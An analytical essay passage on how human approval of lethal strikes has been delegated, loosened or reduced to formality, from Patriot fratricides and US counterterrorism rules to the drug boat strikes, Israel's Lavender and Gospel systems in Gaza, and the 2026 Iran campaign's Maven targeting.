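In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) traces the shootdowns to the way the military buys software. Contractors build to fixed requirements and hear from soldiers only in late testing, when they can no longer change the basic design. He argues that this set the users up to fail. He also cites a similar failure in 1991, when the software of a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia lost precision the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they assumed, without checking, that crews would restart the computer often enough to avoid the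 problem. An Iraqi Scud got through and killed 28 soldiers.

Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, places more responsibility on the crews, arguing that they could see evidence against the computer's classification but gave it too little weight. That fairly describes a crew that could have looked up a target's speed but had learned not to wait. It fits the Tornado case less well, because the battery had no working link to the wider air picture and the aircraft had not answered the battery's query.

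The machine's faults probably did more to cause the deaths than the crews' deference to it, since without the faults the crews would have had no false threat to believe. Deference matters more for judging approvals, because a supervisor who defers to the machine even when it is wrong adds very little protection.

### What changed

After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, began requiring them to get specific permission for each engagement, even in self-defence. This moved the decision to people with a wider view, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask. Patriot launched nothing more in that phase of the war, and fortunately Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. The new rule therefore prevented further mistakes but was not tested in the situation where it was most likely to fail. Similar restrictions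 were still in place in 2017.

The Army also replaced the improvised standby procedure with a setting called Weapon Safe, under which an operator must explicitly approve each engagement. It added oversight above the batteries, taught trainees to question the computer's classifications, and included incidents like those of 2003 in their training. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its identification equipment with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every type of failure.

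In 2006 the Army tested new software and a larger command post meant to correct the problems seen in Iraq. Hawley, whose team took part, reported that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The soldiers had completed their training events without reaching the required standard. A decade later he wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Courses were not much longer, and the Army still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. Under Weapon Safe, an operator could be required to consent to each shot but might still lack the experience to know when to refuse.

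## US counterterrorism strikes: from single approvals to country plans

In 2011 and 2012, seven decision-makers, including President Barack Obama, had to agree before American forces could launch a drone strike in Yemen or Somalia. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* describes the process, citing a leaked study. Two independent kinds of intelligence had to confirm that the target belonged to an approved terrorist group, and a single objection stopped the operation. These officials had more evidence than a Patriot crew and more time to consider it.

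Three presidents have since written new rules for such strikes, and each set lets officials approve a plan that covers many strikes. The rules govern "direct action", the killing or capture of suspected terrorists abroad. Obama's rules applied only outside recognised war zones, which his administration eventually defined as Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, according to Just Security's *The Presidential Policy Guidance for targeting and capture*.

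### Three sets of rules

In each version, an agency that carries out strikes writes a plan stating its aims, targets and legal basis, and how long the authority should last. Obama's officials called this an operational plan, Donald Trump's called it a set of operating principles, and Joe Biden's called it a country plan. Each is a mission envelope, and a single one can cover a whole country.

The government has released censored copies of the White House policies: *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), and *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* (October 2022).

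| | Obama, 2013 | Trump, 2017 | Biden, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved the plan? | The president | The president for a new terrorist group and in two partly censored cases; otherwise the departments' deputy heads | The president |
| Who approved a named target? | The head of the agency if cabinet-level officials all agreed; otherwise the president | Whoever held that power under the plan | The president |
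| Who could grant exceptions? | The president | Whoever approved the plan | The president |
| When did approval lapse? | On the date set in the plan, with a yearly review of names | On the date set in the plan, with an earlier review "if necessary" | On the date set in the plan; for names, at the end of the next annual review |

All three policies favored capture over killing and required near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. No unredacted passage expresses near certainty as a percentage. Officials could make exceptions to these standards but not to the law.

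### Obama: a plan and a list of names

Under the released text of the 2013 guidance, Obama approved the plan, and officials in Washington then approved the people an agency could kill under it. The text did not require him to approve each strike.

The agency proposing a name had to write a profile that pointed out gaps and contradictions in the intelligence. The National Counterterrorism Center wrote its own assessment. Deputy heads of the main departments then considered whether they could confidently conclude that the person posed a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and they had to take credible contrary information into account. If the cabinet-level officials above them all agreed, the head of the proposing agency could approve the name after informing the president, but could not delegate that decision.

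After that, the agency could strike without further approval, provided it was nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt, and capture was not feasible. It had to explain in writing within 48 hours why the strike had met these criteria. Under the plan, the agency itself chose targets such as vehicle bombs and explosives stores, using a procedure it had described in advance. Any amendment to a plan had to pass the same review as the original, which made it difficult to widen the wording unnoticed.

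The agency could ask the president for an exception for a single operation if an unexpected chance arose, or it could write exceptions into its plan at the start. The blog emptywheel (2016) complained that the clause allowing exceptions in plans "essentially eats up the rule book". That overstates the problem, because the president had to approve the plan with the exception in it. But once he approved it, the exception applied to every later strike under the plan, and nobody had to ask again whether a particular strike needed it.

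### Trump: the plan sets the rank

Trump's 2017 principles left much more to be decided in each plan. The agency proposed its targets, the type and expected tempo of its operations, and the "level of delegation for approval". A plan could therefore give strike authority to a commander in the field. The agency did not have to distinguish between named leaders and other targets in its proposal, so a named target no longer needed a separate review in Washington.

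The test for targets also became broader. Under Obama's guidance, a target had to be a person who threatened Americans, but under Trump's it was enough to belong to a group that threatened Americans or was engaged in hostilities against the United States. A junior fighter with no part in any plot against Americans could become a target because of his membership.

An agency that wanted an exception had to list and justify it in the proposal. The agency's general counsel and the National Security Council's legal adviser checked that the proposal was lawful. Counterterrorism officials from several departments reviewed it, and the deputy heads of those departments gave final agreement unless someone dissented or the plan had to go to the president. Gulf News notes that the principles allowed flexibility on exceptions even to the standard on civilian deaths. Obama's guidance had allowed a strike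 without near certainty only in "extraordinary circumstances", while Trump's let officials vary the standard "where necessary".

An exception can look modest when officials consider a single strike. Suppose near certainty means at most a 2 per cent chance of harming a civilian, and an exception raises the limit to 10 per cent. Over 30 strikes at the limit, the chance of harming civilians at least once rises from 45 per cent to 96 per cent, if the risks are independent. Whoever approves the plan accepts this increase in the overall risk, but the proposal may well give only the limits for each strike. The general's plan for her forty drones would need such an exception under any of the three policies, because it allows up to two expected civilian deaths per attack.

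Plans for different countries could differ in all these respects. The 2017 principles required agencies to replace "all current, varied delegations of authority" by 14 December that year, so commanders' powers evidently differed already. CBS News reports that strikes during Trump's first term required the host government's consent, with exceptions in countries such as Afghanistan. Biden's White House suspended the principles while it considered whether to tighten them. The principles it released include none of the country plans, so outsiders cannot compare the limits for Somalia with those for Yemen, or count how many plans relaxed the standard on civilian deaths.

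The requirements for periodic review were fairly loose. Officials had to review the principles themselves every year, but an agency could propose how long its own plan should last. The released text required a report within 14 days of the end of an operation or campaign, or when officials were considering renewing it. The first report on a "persistent campaign" under that clause might therefore not be due until the agency asked to continue.

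### Biden: names again, with a way round them

Biden's memorandum moved the approval of named targets back to Washington and gave it to the president himself. The agency still chose when to strike, but it had to notify the White House of each strike as it happened. Every change to a country plan had to go through the full review again.

Anyone not on the president's list could be a target only through a "variance", Biden's term for an exception. The president could grant variances one at a time or in advance inside a country plan, so his memorandum still allowed him to approve a whole class of unnamed targets with one signature. Unlike the 2017 rules, the memorandum required that signature to be the president's own. Approval of a name lasted until officials completed the next annual review, so a late review would extend it.

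Neither the 2017 nor the 2022 policy covered self-defence, including the defence of foreign partners. CBS News reports that US Africa Command, which runs operations in Somalia, typically approves defensive strikes itself. So a commander who found Washington slow had the same reason as the strike teams in Syria to call a strike defensive.

### The loosening of 2025

Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 30 January 2025 and reinstated his own 2017 principles, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). The following month Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, met leaders of Africa Command in Germany and signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to choose targets. He confirmed CBS News's report of the change on social media.

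Officials described the change somewhat differently. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes* reported that commanders no longer needed case-by-case approval from Washington. An official told Air Force Times (2025) that senior officers could strike without asking the White House if the target already had an official terrorist designation. It is unclear how Hegseth's directive fits with the reinstated principles, or whether he gave the same freedom to commands outside Africa.

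If the official was right about designations, the list of designated groups became one of the limits on commanders. Adding a group to the list would then expand what they could attack, even if no one amended a strike policy.

### Drug boats

In August 2025, WLRN (2025) reported that Trump had secretly signed a directive for the Pentagon to use force against certain Latin American drug cartels that his administration had designated as terrorist organisations. American forces attacked the first boat in the Caribbean on 2 September. The campaign was still going on fifteen months later, when a strike on 30 November 2026 killed six people (Ceder, 2026). The advocacy group WOLA (2025), which keeps a running tally, counts 249 deaths in 70 strikes.

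The full terms of the orders remain secret. The White House bases the strikes on the president's constitutional powers and on self-defence. It does not cite the law that Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, as it does for strikes on Islamic State in Nigeria. *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026) describes a classified Justice Department opinion that treats the drugs as lawful military targets because selling them pays for the cartels' supposed war with the United States. The opinion comes with a secret list of groups. *Killing Spree* (Isacson and Walsh, 2026), a WOLA report that calls the strikes murder, dates the opinion to 5 September, three days after the first strike. Government lawyers may have given the same advice earlier.

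It is also uncertain whether the 2017 principles apply to the boat strikes. The White House calls them the framework for direct action since January 2025, but does not mention an approved plan for the boats. If they do apply, the strikes are hard to reconcile with the standard that officials use lethal force only when there is no reasonable alternative. The Coast Guard stops drug boats in the same waters and arrests their crews. Two former officers quoted by Isacson and Walsh say it has done so more than 1,000 times without deliberately killing anyone. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued after the first strike that interdiction does not work, because cartels expect to lose 2 per cent of their cargo and budget for it. Officials may have used that argument to justify an exception, or may have decided that they did not need one. Southern Command, which runs operations in the region,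 told the Pentagon's inspector general that it could not publicly describe how it chooses between a strike and an arrest.

### Who approved each boat strike

At least three people took part in approving the first strike. Trump had signed the directive. Hegseth authorised the attack and watched it live, according to Michigan Public (2025). Turse reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of the Joint Special Operations Command, consulted his legal adviser, Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, before ordering a Navy SEAL unit to fire on the boat and its 11 occupants.

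The military's announcements usually credit one official with directing a strike. By mid-July 2026, Isacson and Walsh had counted 19 that named Trump, 14 that named Hegseth and 30 that named General Francis Donovan, the head of Southern Command. Donovan's name first appears with the strike of 5 February 2026 in Just Security's *Timeline of Boat Strikes and Related Actions*, and U.S. Southern Command's *Lethal Kinetic Strike, August 25, 2026* (2026) still credits him. The regional commander was now, at least officially, making decisions that the announcements had credited to the president and the defense secretary.

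But an announcement that Trump "directed" a strike could mean that he looked at the evidence on that boat, or only that he signed the order under which someone else looked at it. The announcements therefore show a change in who took public responsibility, but the change in who made the decision may have been smaller.

### Whether the limits moved

The area widened in practice within two months. All the strikes were in the Caribbean until forces hit a boat in the eastern Pacific on 21 October 2025 (Daily Herald). By the end of November 2026, strikes had killed 152 people in the Pacific, 86 in the Caribbean and 11 in places the military did not specify, according to *US Boat Strike Kills Six After Month-Long Pause* (2026).

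This would be envelope creep if Trump had approved strikes only in the Caribbean and subordinates had extended them to the Pacific. If his directive covered both oceans from the start, commanders were acting within the authority he had given them. The directive is secret, so outsiders cannot tell which happened.

The number of possible targets grew too. The State Department listed four foreign terrorist organisations in the Americas when Trump returned to office, and 24 by mid-2026. A designation does not by itself authorise a strike, and the secret list attached to the legal opinion may be shorter or longer. Public descriptions of targets have also become vaguer. In October 2025 Hegseth said that one boat carried members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. Many announcements in 2026 said only that "Designated Terrorist Organizations" operated the boat.

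A government official who had read the legal opinion told Turse the United States had killed people whom even the opinion did not cover. Southern Command denied this, saying every target met the opinion's criteria. The command has cited "confirmed intelligence" for its strikes, but CBS News' *Another U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat kills 4, SOUTHCOM says* (2026) notes that the command gave no evidence the boat it hit on 4 October was carrying drugs. According to Isacson and Walsh, defence officials reportedly do not know who many of the dead were, and consider it enough that they were "affiliates" of a listed group. Obama's guidance would have required near certainty of a named target's identity.

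### Before and after Donovan

Approval moved down to a commander in February 2026, so strikes before and after the handover can be roughly compared. The deaths attributed to Trump's and Hegseth's strikes total 126, the same number as were killed from September to the end of January. Donovan's strikes account for everyone killed from February to mid-July.

| | Strikes | Deaths | Deaths per strike |
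|---|---|---|---|
| Trump or Hegseth, September 2025 to January 2026 | 33 | 126 | 3.8 |
| Donovan, February to mid-July 2026 | 30 | 95 | 3.2 |

The pace then fell, with no reported deaths in July and 28 from August to November. These figures do not support the expectation that a commander would strike more freely than a president.

The counts do not show that delegation made the campaign more restrained either. Most of the deaths before the handover came early, with 45 in October and 40 in December. January had only three, so the pace had already dropped before Donovan's name appeared. American forces also raided Caracas in January, with support from some of the ships used in the boat strikes. In the spring, the military moved more attack aircraft to El Salvador and Puerto Rico. After dozens of boats had been destroyed, smugglers had good reason to change their routes or send smaller crews.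 Any of these factors could have changed the counts even if the approval process had stayed the same. The counts may also be incomplete, since they rely on what the military chose to announce, and Southern Command told the inspector general that it could not release a full accounting.

Deaths per strike is a particularly poor measure of judgment here, because a strike that kills two smugglers counts the same as one that kills two fishermen. The figure could fall even as the decisions got worse.

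### Slow review and missing refusals

Military leaders had a reasonable complaint about review in Washington. The official who spoke to Air Force Times said they thought the White House was too involved in strikes under Biden, and that this made them too slow to hit targets that would soon move. A commander may also know more about a target than a deputy secretary with a dozen other papers to read that day.

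Central review can also become a formality if all seven approvers read the same intelligence file and each assumes that another has checked it, much as Patriot's designers and crews relied on each other. If each approver independently caught half of all bad requests, only one in 128 would get past them all. In the extreme case, where they all miss the same errors, half would get through. None of the released policies required the government to publish how often reviewers refused requests, so it is hard to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

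Delegation weakens independent review of strikes. Under Obama's guidance, an official in another department could object to targeting a particular person, which forced the decision up to the president. When a regional commander approves a strike, the people best placed to object are on his own staff and depend on him for their careers. His lawyers are the most obvious check. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, saying he wanted no "roadblocks to orders given by a commander-in-chief". A senior defence official told CBS News that the new rules could weaken terrorist groups faster but would also raise the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

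The need for speed justifies delegating a decision only when time is short. After the first boat exploded on 2 September, two survivors climbed onto part of the overturned hull and drifted for about 45 minutes. Bradley consulted Hamaguchi again, and a second missile killed them. Bradley had time to ask Hegseth, who had authorised an attack on a moving speedboat, not on two men clinging to wreckage. Hegseth later said Bradley had "complete authority" to make that decision, so Bradley did not need to ask. Hegseth had gone to his next meeting, and said he learned of the second strike a couple of hours later.

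## Gaza since October 2023: wider limits and faster review

Journalists know far more about Israel's limits in Gaza than about the secret limits on the boat strikes. Most of what they know comes from soldiers and officers who helped choose targets there and spoke anonymously. The first complaint in their reporting is that the Israeli military ordered its officers to accept many more civilian deaths. The second is that officers barely looked at targets picked by software before approving them. The military admits changing its rules but says it stayed within the law. It denies that review became a formality.

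### The order of 7 October

On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas-led gunmen from Gaza killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. At 1 p.m. that day, an order gave mid-ranking Israeli officers wider authority to launch strikes and let them risk up to 20 civilian lives in each one, according to Israel Hayom's (2024) summary of a December 2024 New York Times investigation into the military's response. In earlier wars with Hamas, The Jerusalem Post notes, officers could generally risk no civilian lives, sometimes five and rarely ten.

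The order also permitted strikes on thousands of junior fighters and minor military sites. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* reports that together the changes let officers bomb a rank-and-file militant at home among his relatives and neighbours, whereas previously they had to wait until he was alone outside.

The Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped select or vet targets, and drew on dozens of military records, according to Common Dreams' *Times Report on IDF's Lack of Civilian Protections in Gaza*. Casualty records fit the Times's account. Airwars, a London group that monitors harm to civilians, found that when civilians died alongside family members in October 2023, at least 15 family members died on average, more than in any other conflict it had documented.

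On 8 October a second order allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day. The military later removed this daily limit, which may have mattered more than raising the limit per strike from five to 20. About 48 hours into the war, Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, according to an Israeli newspaper account cited in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026). At 750 targets a day, a daily limit of 500 would allow strikes to endanger an average of two-thirds of a civilian per target. Twenty-five strikes that each endangered 20 civilians would have reached the limit, so somebody would have had to decide which crowded houses were worth bombing. Without the daily limit, each officer could endanger up to 20 civilians per strike regardless of what other officers had done. The general, by contrast,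 has forty drones, which limits her total to eighty expected deaths.

Ben Daniel, who calls the war a genocide, argues that the law of war has the same gap because its tests apply to one attack at a time. Thousands of strikes can each pass those tests without anyone judging them as a whole.

### One step, then several revisions

On 7 October the military's leaders knowingly raised its old ceiling to 20 in a single order, so the change was not envelope creep. A senior officer told the Times that they believed Israel's existence was at stake.

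The decision, though deliberate, may still have been hasty. The attack began that morning and the order went out at 1 p.m., so whoever approved it had at most a few hours to consider it, during an emergency. The 500 limit suggests that by the next day someone had thought about the total.

Later revisions both lowered and raised the limit. For *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war. A senior officer he calls B. said the limit for a junior militant was 15 civilians in the first week, although officers did not really count the people in each house. It then fell to five. B. said this made attacks very difficult, because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. The military then raised the limit again. If it did so because of that difficulty, commanders were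 adjusting the threshold to allow the attacks they wanted, even though a threshold is supposed to prevent some of them.

B.'s numbers differ from those in the Times, and Abraham's other sources disagreed about whether the early limit was 15 or 20. The sources may have served in different units or remembered different weeks. Reuters reports that from November 2023 the military halved the number of civilians that officers could risk in attacks on low-level targets. Halving a limit of 20 leaves ten, a number that officers could only rarely risk before the war. JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* likewise reports that the military tightened some rules but still tolerated more civilian deaths than before the war.

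Senior commanders still had to approve attacks near schools and clinics. The Times found that they regularly did, though that alone does not prove rubber-stamping. The high command also approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders that it knew could endanger more than 100 civilians. One of Abraham's sources said the military had worked out how many deaths to accept for a brigade commander, how many for a battalion commander, and so on. If so, even the most serious approvals may have consisted largely of checking the target's rank against a preset limit.

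American rules in the war against Islamic State were much stricter, at least formally. Abraham cites General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that war, who said the limit on civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero. Gersten needed special permission from the head of Central Command to risk killing 15 civilians.

Israeli commanders also faced pressure from Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister. When Halevi reported the 1,500 targets, Netanyahu reportedly asked why there were not 5,000. Halevi replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Netanyahu said he didn't care about targets and told him to bring down buildings. Halevi's answer implies that the approved list still limited the bombing at that point, and that a longer list would remove the limit.

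### Refilling the list

The Washington Post reported in a December 2024 investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, that each target on the old list had needed at least two independent sources, and that a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. Aviv Kohavi, Halevi's predecessor, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that a new machine produced 100 a day. By 10 November 2023 the military said it had attacked 15,000 targets, which analysts would have needed 300 years to find at the old rate.

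Gospel is a decision-support system that proposes buildings and other structures to attack. It uses hundreds of algorithms to search intercepted messages, satellite pictures and social media for signs of targets such as tunnels and rockets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds the approved ones to the target list. Lavender, a similar system for people, compares almost everyone in Gaza with known militants and rates each person from 1 to 100. Joining a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise the rating, as can changing phones or addresses often. A third program, "Where's Daddy?", alerts officers when a man marked as a target enters his family's home.

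The Post's sources said that intelligence reports did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human analyst, so senior commanders could not easily tell which they were relying on. A former senior official doubted that even the people preparing the reports always knew.

### Twenty seconds or five hours

According to Abraham's sources, officers at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that it was right about Hamas affiliation in 90 per cent of cases. The military then gave sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists, and officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the software had marked someone.

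B. said he then spent about 20 seconds on each junior target and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, often by listening to the target's voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. If so, the strike could go ahead, subject to an estimate of civilian deaths. B. thought he had "zero added value as a human".

The check could catch very few mistakes. B. said most of Lavender's errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, and the check would miss all of these. If B. described the procedure correctly, it fails on sensitivity to the merits.

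The military rejected this account. It told Abraham that its software only assists officers, that an analyst must independently verify every target, and that officers assess the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. It has also described Lavender as a database, not a list of confirmed operatives. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the two accounts partly agree. In both, software does the initial screening, but they differ on what analysts do afterwards. The military mostly cited its rules, while Abraham's sources described what they did, so both accounts could be accurate if officers cut short the review that the rules required.

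The Post's investigation falls between the two. Its reporters interviewed more than a dozen people, many of them anonymously, and found that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the war, the military reduced the human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. One person familiar with the work thought that was acceptable in wartime, but objected that soldiers "sometimes cut all the work". The Post also reported that at certain times the only check was that the target was male, and that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions.

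A staff shortage does not fully explain such short checks. Abraham's sources said Lavender marked up to 37,000 people at its peak. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war. If all of them had vetted names for eight hours a day, they could have checked all 37,000 in about eight days, spending half an hour on each. They also had buildings to vet, and the list kept changing, but they could probably have spent more than 20 seconds on each name. Another of Abraham's sources defended the short checks, arguing that only a senior commander was worth an intelligence officer's time.

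### Who set the cut-off

In a footnote to their experiment with West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. They cite only the Post's article, which partly supports them. It reports some reviews that lasted hours, so the 20-second check was not universal, but it also reports checks as cursory as the one B. described.

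Their point about confidence levels is stronger, and Abraham's own evidence supports it. A rating makes someone a target only after a person sets the threshold. In a 2023 lecture, the commander of the military's data science centre said that his staff ranked the results and determined the threshold for an attack. When the military approved the lists after the sample, it also accepted that about one in ten of the people marked would be marked by mistake.

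If commanders chose the cut-off, they exercised the most important judgment when they set the limits. The officer with 20 seconds for review was applying their decision, much as an Aegis crew applies the captain's doctrine statement, so the length of his review would reveal little about whether anyone had exercised judgment. An inquiry would learn more by asking the commanders what error rate they accepted, how they measured it and who was allowed to change it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* also argues that human involvement matters most in setting the threshold for identification.

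B. thought the statistical approach had a moral advantage. He trusted it more than he would trust a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, as many of his colleagues had. This is the usual argument for deciding before the fight. The military did at least test the software before relying on it.

But the sample measured Lavender at one time, and the cut-off varied. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at his team to bring more. To use invented numbers, suppose 20,000 people score above a high cut-off and 5 per cent of them are not militants. Lowering the cut-off adds 17,000 people, of whom 20 per cent are not militants. The list grows by 85 per cent, but the number of people on it by mistake rises from 1,000 to 4,400. A commander's approval of the first list would not have covered the second.

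It is unclear who lowered the cut-off on those days, or whether anyone took a new sample afterwards. B. said that when the military defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, the software began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team had included civil defence workers in the training data. A third had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks was falling. He later thought this was a serious decision, and said that such decisions "were not made at high levels".

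This is much closer to envelope creep than the order of 7 October was. Commanders changed the civilian casualty threshold by order, but people trying to keep up the pace seem to have widened the definition of a target through daily adjustments. If so, Kahn and colleagues are right about where the important judgment lay, but the commanders may not have exercised all of it.

The two limits also compound each other. If ten strikes each kill the marked person and 20 bystanders, and one of the ten marked people was misidentified, the strikes kill nine militants and 201 civilians. The mistaken strike kills 21 civilians for no military gain. An official who approved the error rate and the casualty threshold on separate occasions might never see the combined toll.

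### Counting people who might be at home

Whether a strike fell within the limit of 20 depended on an estimate of how many people were in the building. Before the war, intelligence staff spent a long time finding this out for each house. Abraham's sources said that software now took the number of pre-war residents and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly fled. By this method, a building with 40 registered residents in a half-empty district would count as 20 and fall within the limit, even if all 40 were still there. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

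A soldier told the Post that his unit used a similar method to estimate civilian casualties for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts estimated the number of people in a district from phones connecting to a nearby tower, then divided it by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light and the building went to a commander for a decision. The method missed people whose phones were switched off or out of power, and children without phones. The commander might therefore weigh the strike carefully but still rely on a figure that had little to do with the building.

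The estimate could also be out of date. One of Abraham's sources described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. By the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families were still in the building.

Abraham's sources said that, to save time, the military stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior targets. The air force told analysts whether the building had blown up, and the analysts moved on. That would have deprived commanders of the best evidence for resetting either limit, because they could not have compared estimated deaths with real ones or found out whether the error rate was still one in ten.

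The military told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced civilian harm and made the process more accurate. That could be true of an individual strike, if the software correctly located a rocket launcher that an analyst would have thought was in a different building. Total civilian harm could still rise, because the same software made thousands more strikes possible.

### New testimony, and no ruling

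Almost everything known about the seconds spent on each target, the check that the target was a man, the error rate and the moving cut-off comes from anonymous sources. They had good reason to withhold their names, because Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission. The evidence for wider limits is firmer because the military has confirmed that it changed the rules. The exact numbers, however, come from the journalists' sources and documents.

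More officers have since spoken in the film *NAZA*, which won a prize at the Venice festival in September 2026 and is named after the military's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. With their faces hidden and voices altered, 24 soldiers and officers describe the remote killing of Palestinians in Gaza. One says the military approved the deaths of 500 people for one target, according to *Netanyahu Orders Investigation and Prosecution of Israeli Soldiers in NAZA* (Akram-Boshar, 2026). That is well above the figure of about 300 that Abraham's article gave for a strike on the commander of a Hamas brigade. Abraham also directed the film and conducted its interviews, so although it adds witnesses, it is not an independent check on his earlier reporting.

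In October 2026 Netanyahu ordered the attorney general and the heads of the military and the Shin Bet security service to identify and prosecute those involved in the film. He called it false and misleading, and wanted them charged with criminal defamation and serious information security offences. The information security charges would make more sense if at least some of what the soldiers revealed was genuine.

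No court or official inquiry seems to have ruled publicly on how officers used Lavender. The Post notes that South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice raises the question of whether software made crucial bombing decisions. Israel denies the charge. Woodcock and Rehak, interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), discuss an analysis that concludes Lavender violates international humanitarian law, but the analysis is a legal argument, not a court judgment. Israel's military justice system has investigated a handful of notorious incidents. By September 2026 it had convicted two soldiers of harming Palestinians since the war began, according to Owen's *Israel's military 'justice' system is working exactly as intended* (2026).

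## Iran, 2026: thousands of targets and a school in Minab

In Gaza the Israeli military struggled to keep its target list full, but American analysts had been adding Iranian sites to theirs for decades. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the analysts could not re-check all the sites in time. That morning American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, and more than 150 people died, most of them children. The target records still listed the building as part of a naval base.

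A school with a fixed location and its own website is much easier to check than a man whom Lavender has marked because of his phone habits. Yet CNN reported in July 2026 that senior commanders had approved targets after bypassing warnings that the intelligence behind them was years old. If so, human approval failed in a case where reviewers had an unusually good chance of catching the error.

### From a record to a strike list

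The base belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces with its own navy. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that it would have been a "deliberate target", one that planners choose in advance from intelligence and satellite pictures. His account, based partly on interviews with former military leaders, and later reporting suggest roughly this route from a record to a missile:

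1. Analysts describe the site in a database. The official one, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people entering updates by hand.
2. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of possible targets, which military lawyers can examine.
3. A commander may order "target vetting", a check on whether the underlying intelligence is accurate.
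4. A senior officer approves the target for a strike list.
5. One or two days before the attack, reviewers look at the target again. If they notice something odd, they normally ask for software to compare old and new images of the site.

Target vetting is optional, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. It is unclear whether anyone ordered vetting for Iran or asked for the image comparison. A senior officer did have to approve each target before it could join a strike list, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*, a detailed summary of CNN's July report. The officer who approved the Minab compound remains unidentified.

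Palantir's Maven Smart System connects much of this work. This decision-support system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, when analysts often spent sixteen hours a day watching drone video. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the current version combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. When a commander picks a target on the screen, Maven proposes a unit, a line of attack and a weapon. It can also list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance.

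During the campaign, Maven included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Accounts differ on how much Claude did. The Decoder cites earlier reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) wrote that it helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Both accounts could be accurate if an analyst has to turn each point of interest into a target.

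### What became faster

In May 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, submitted a *Written Statement for the Record* to Congress (Stanley, 2026). He credited Maven and a related data platform with enabling American forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" and cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds". According to the White House, the forces hit those targets in 38 days, which is about 340 a day or one every four minutes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they had already hit 5,500 by 11 March, so the average fell from about 460 a day in the first twelve days to fewer than 300 a day afterwards.

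These figures do not measure how long anyone spent approving a target. Analysts could have chosen a missile base years before the war, and lawyers could have cleared it long before the attack. The pace is a better guide to the pressure on officers who approved targets found during the fighting.

Stanley said that synchronising targeting in Central Command's region, which presumably means agreeing who attacks what and when, had gone from weeks to hours, but he did not say exactly which steps now take seconds. Albergotti says Maven reduces hours or days of strike planning to minutes. Klare adds that after an attack it can process the damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. Nearly all of this happens after a site has entered the records. Correcting an old record in MIDB was still largely manual work, so the military had become much faster at using its records than at checking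 them.

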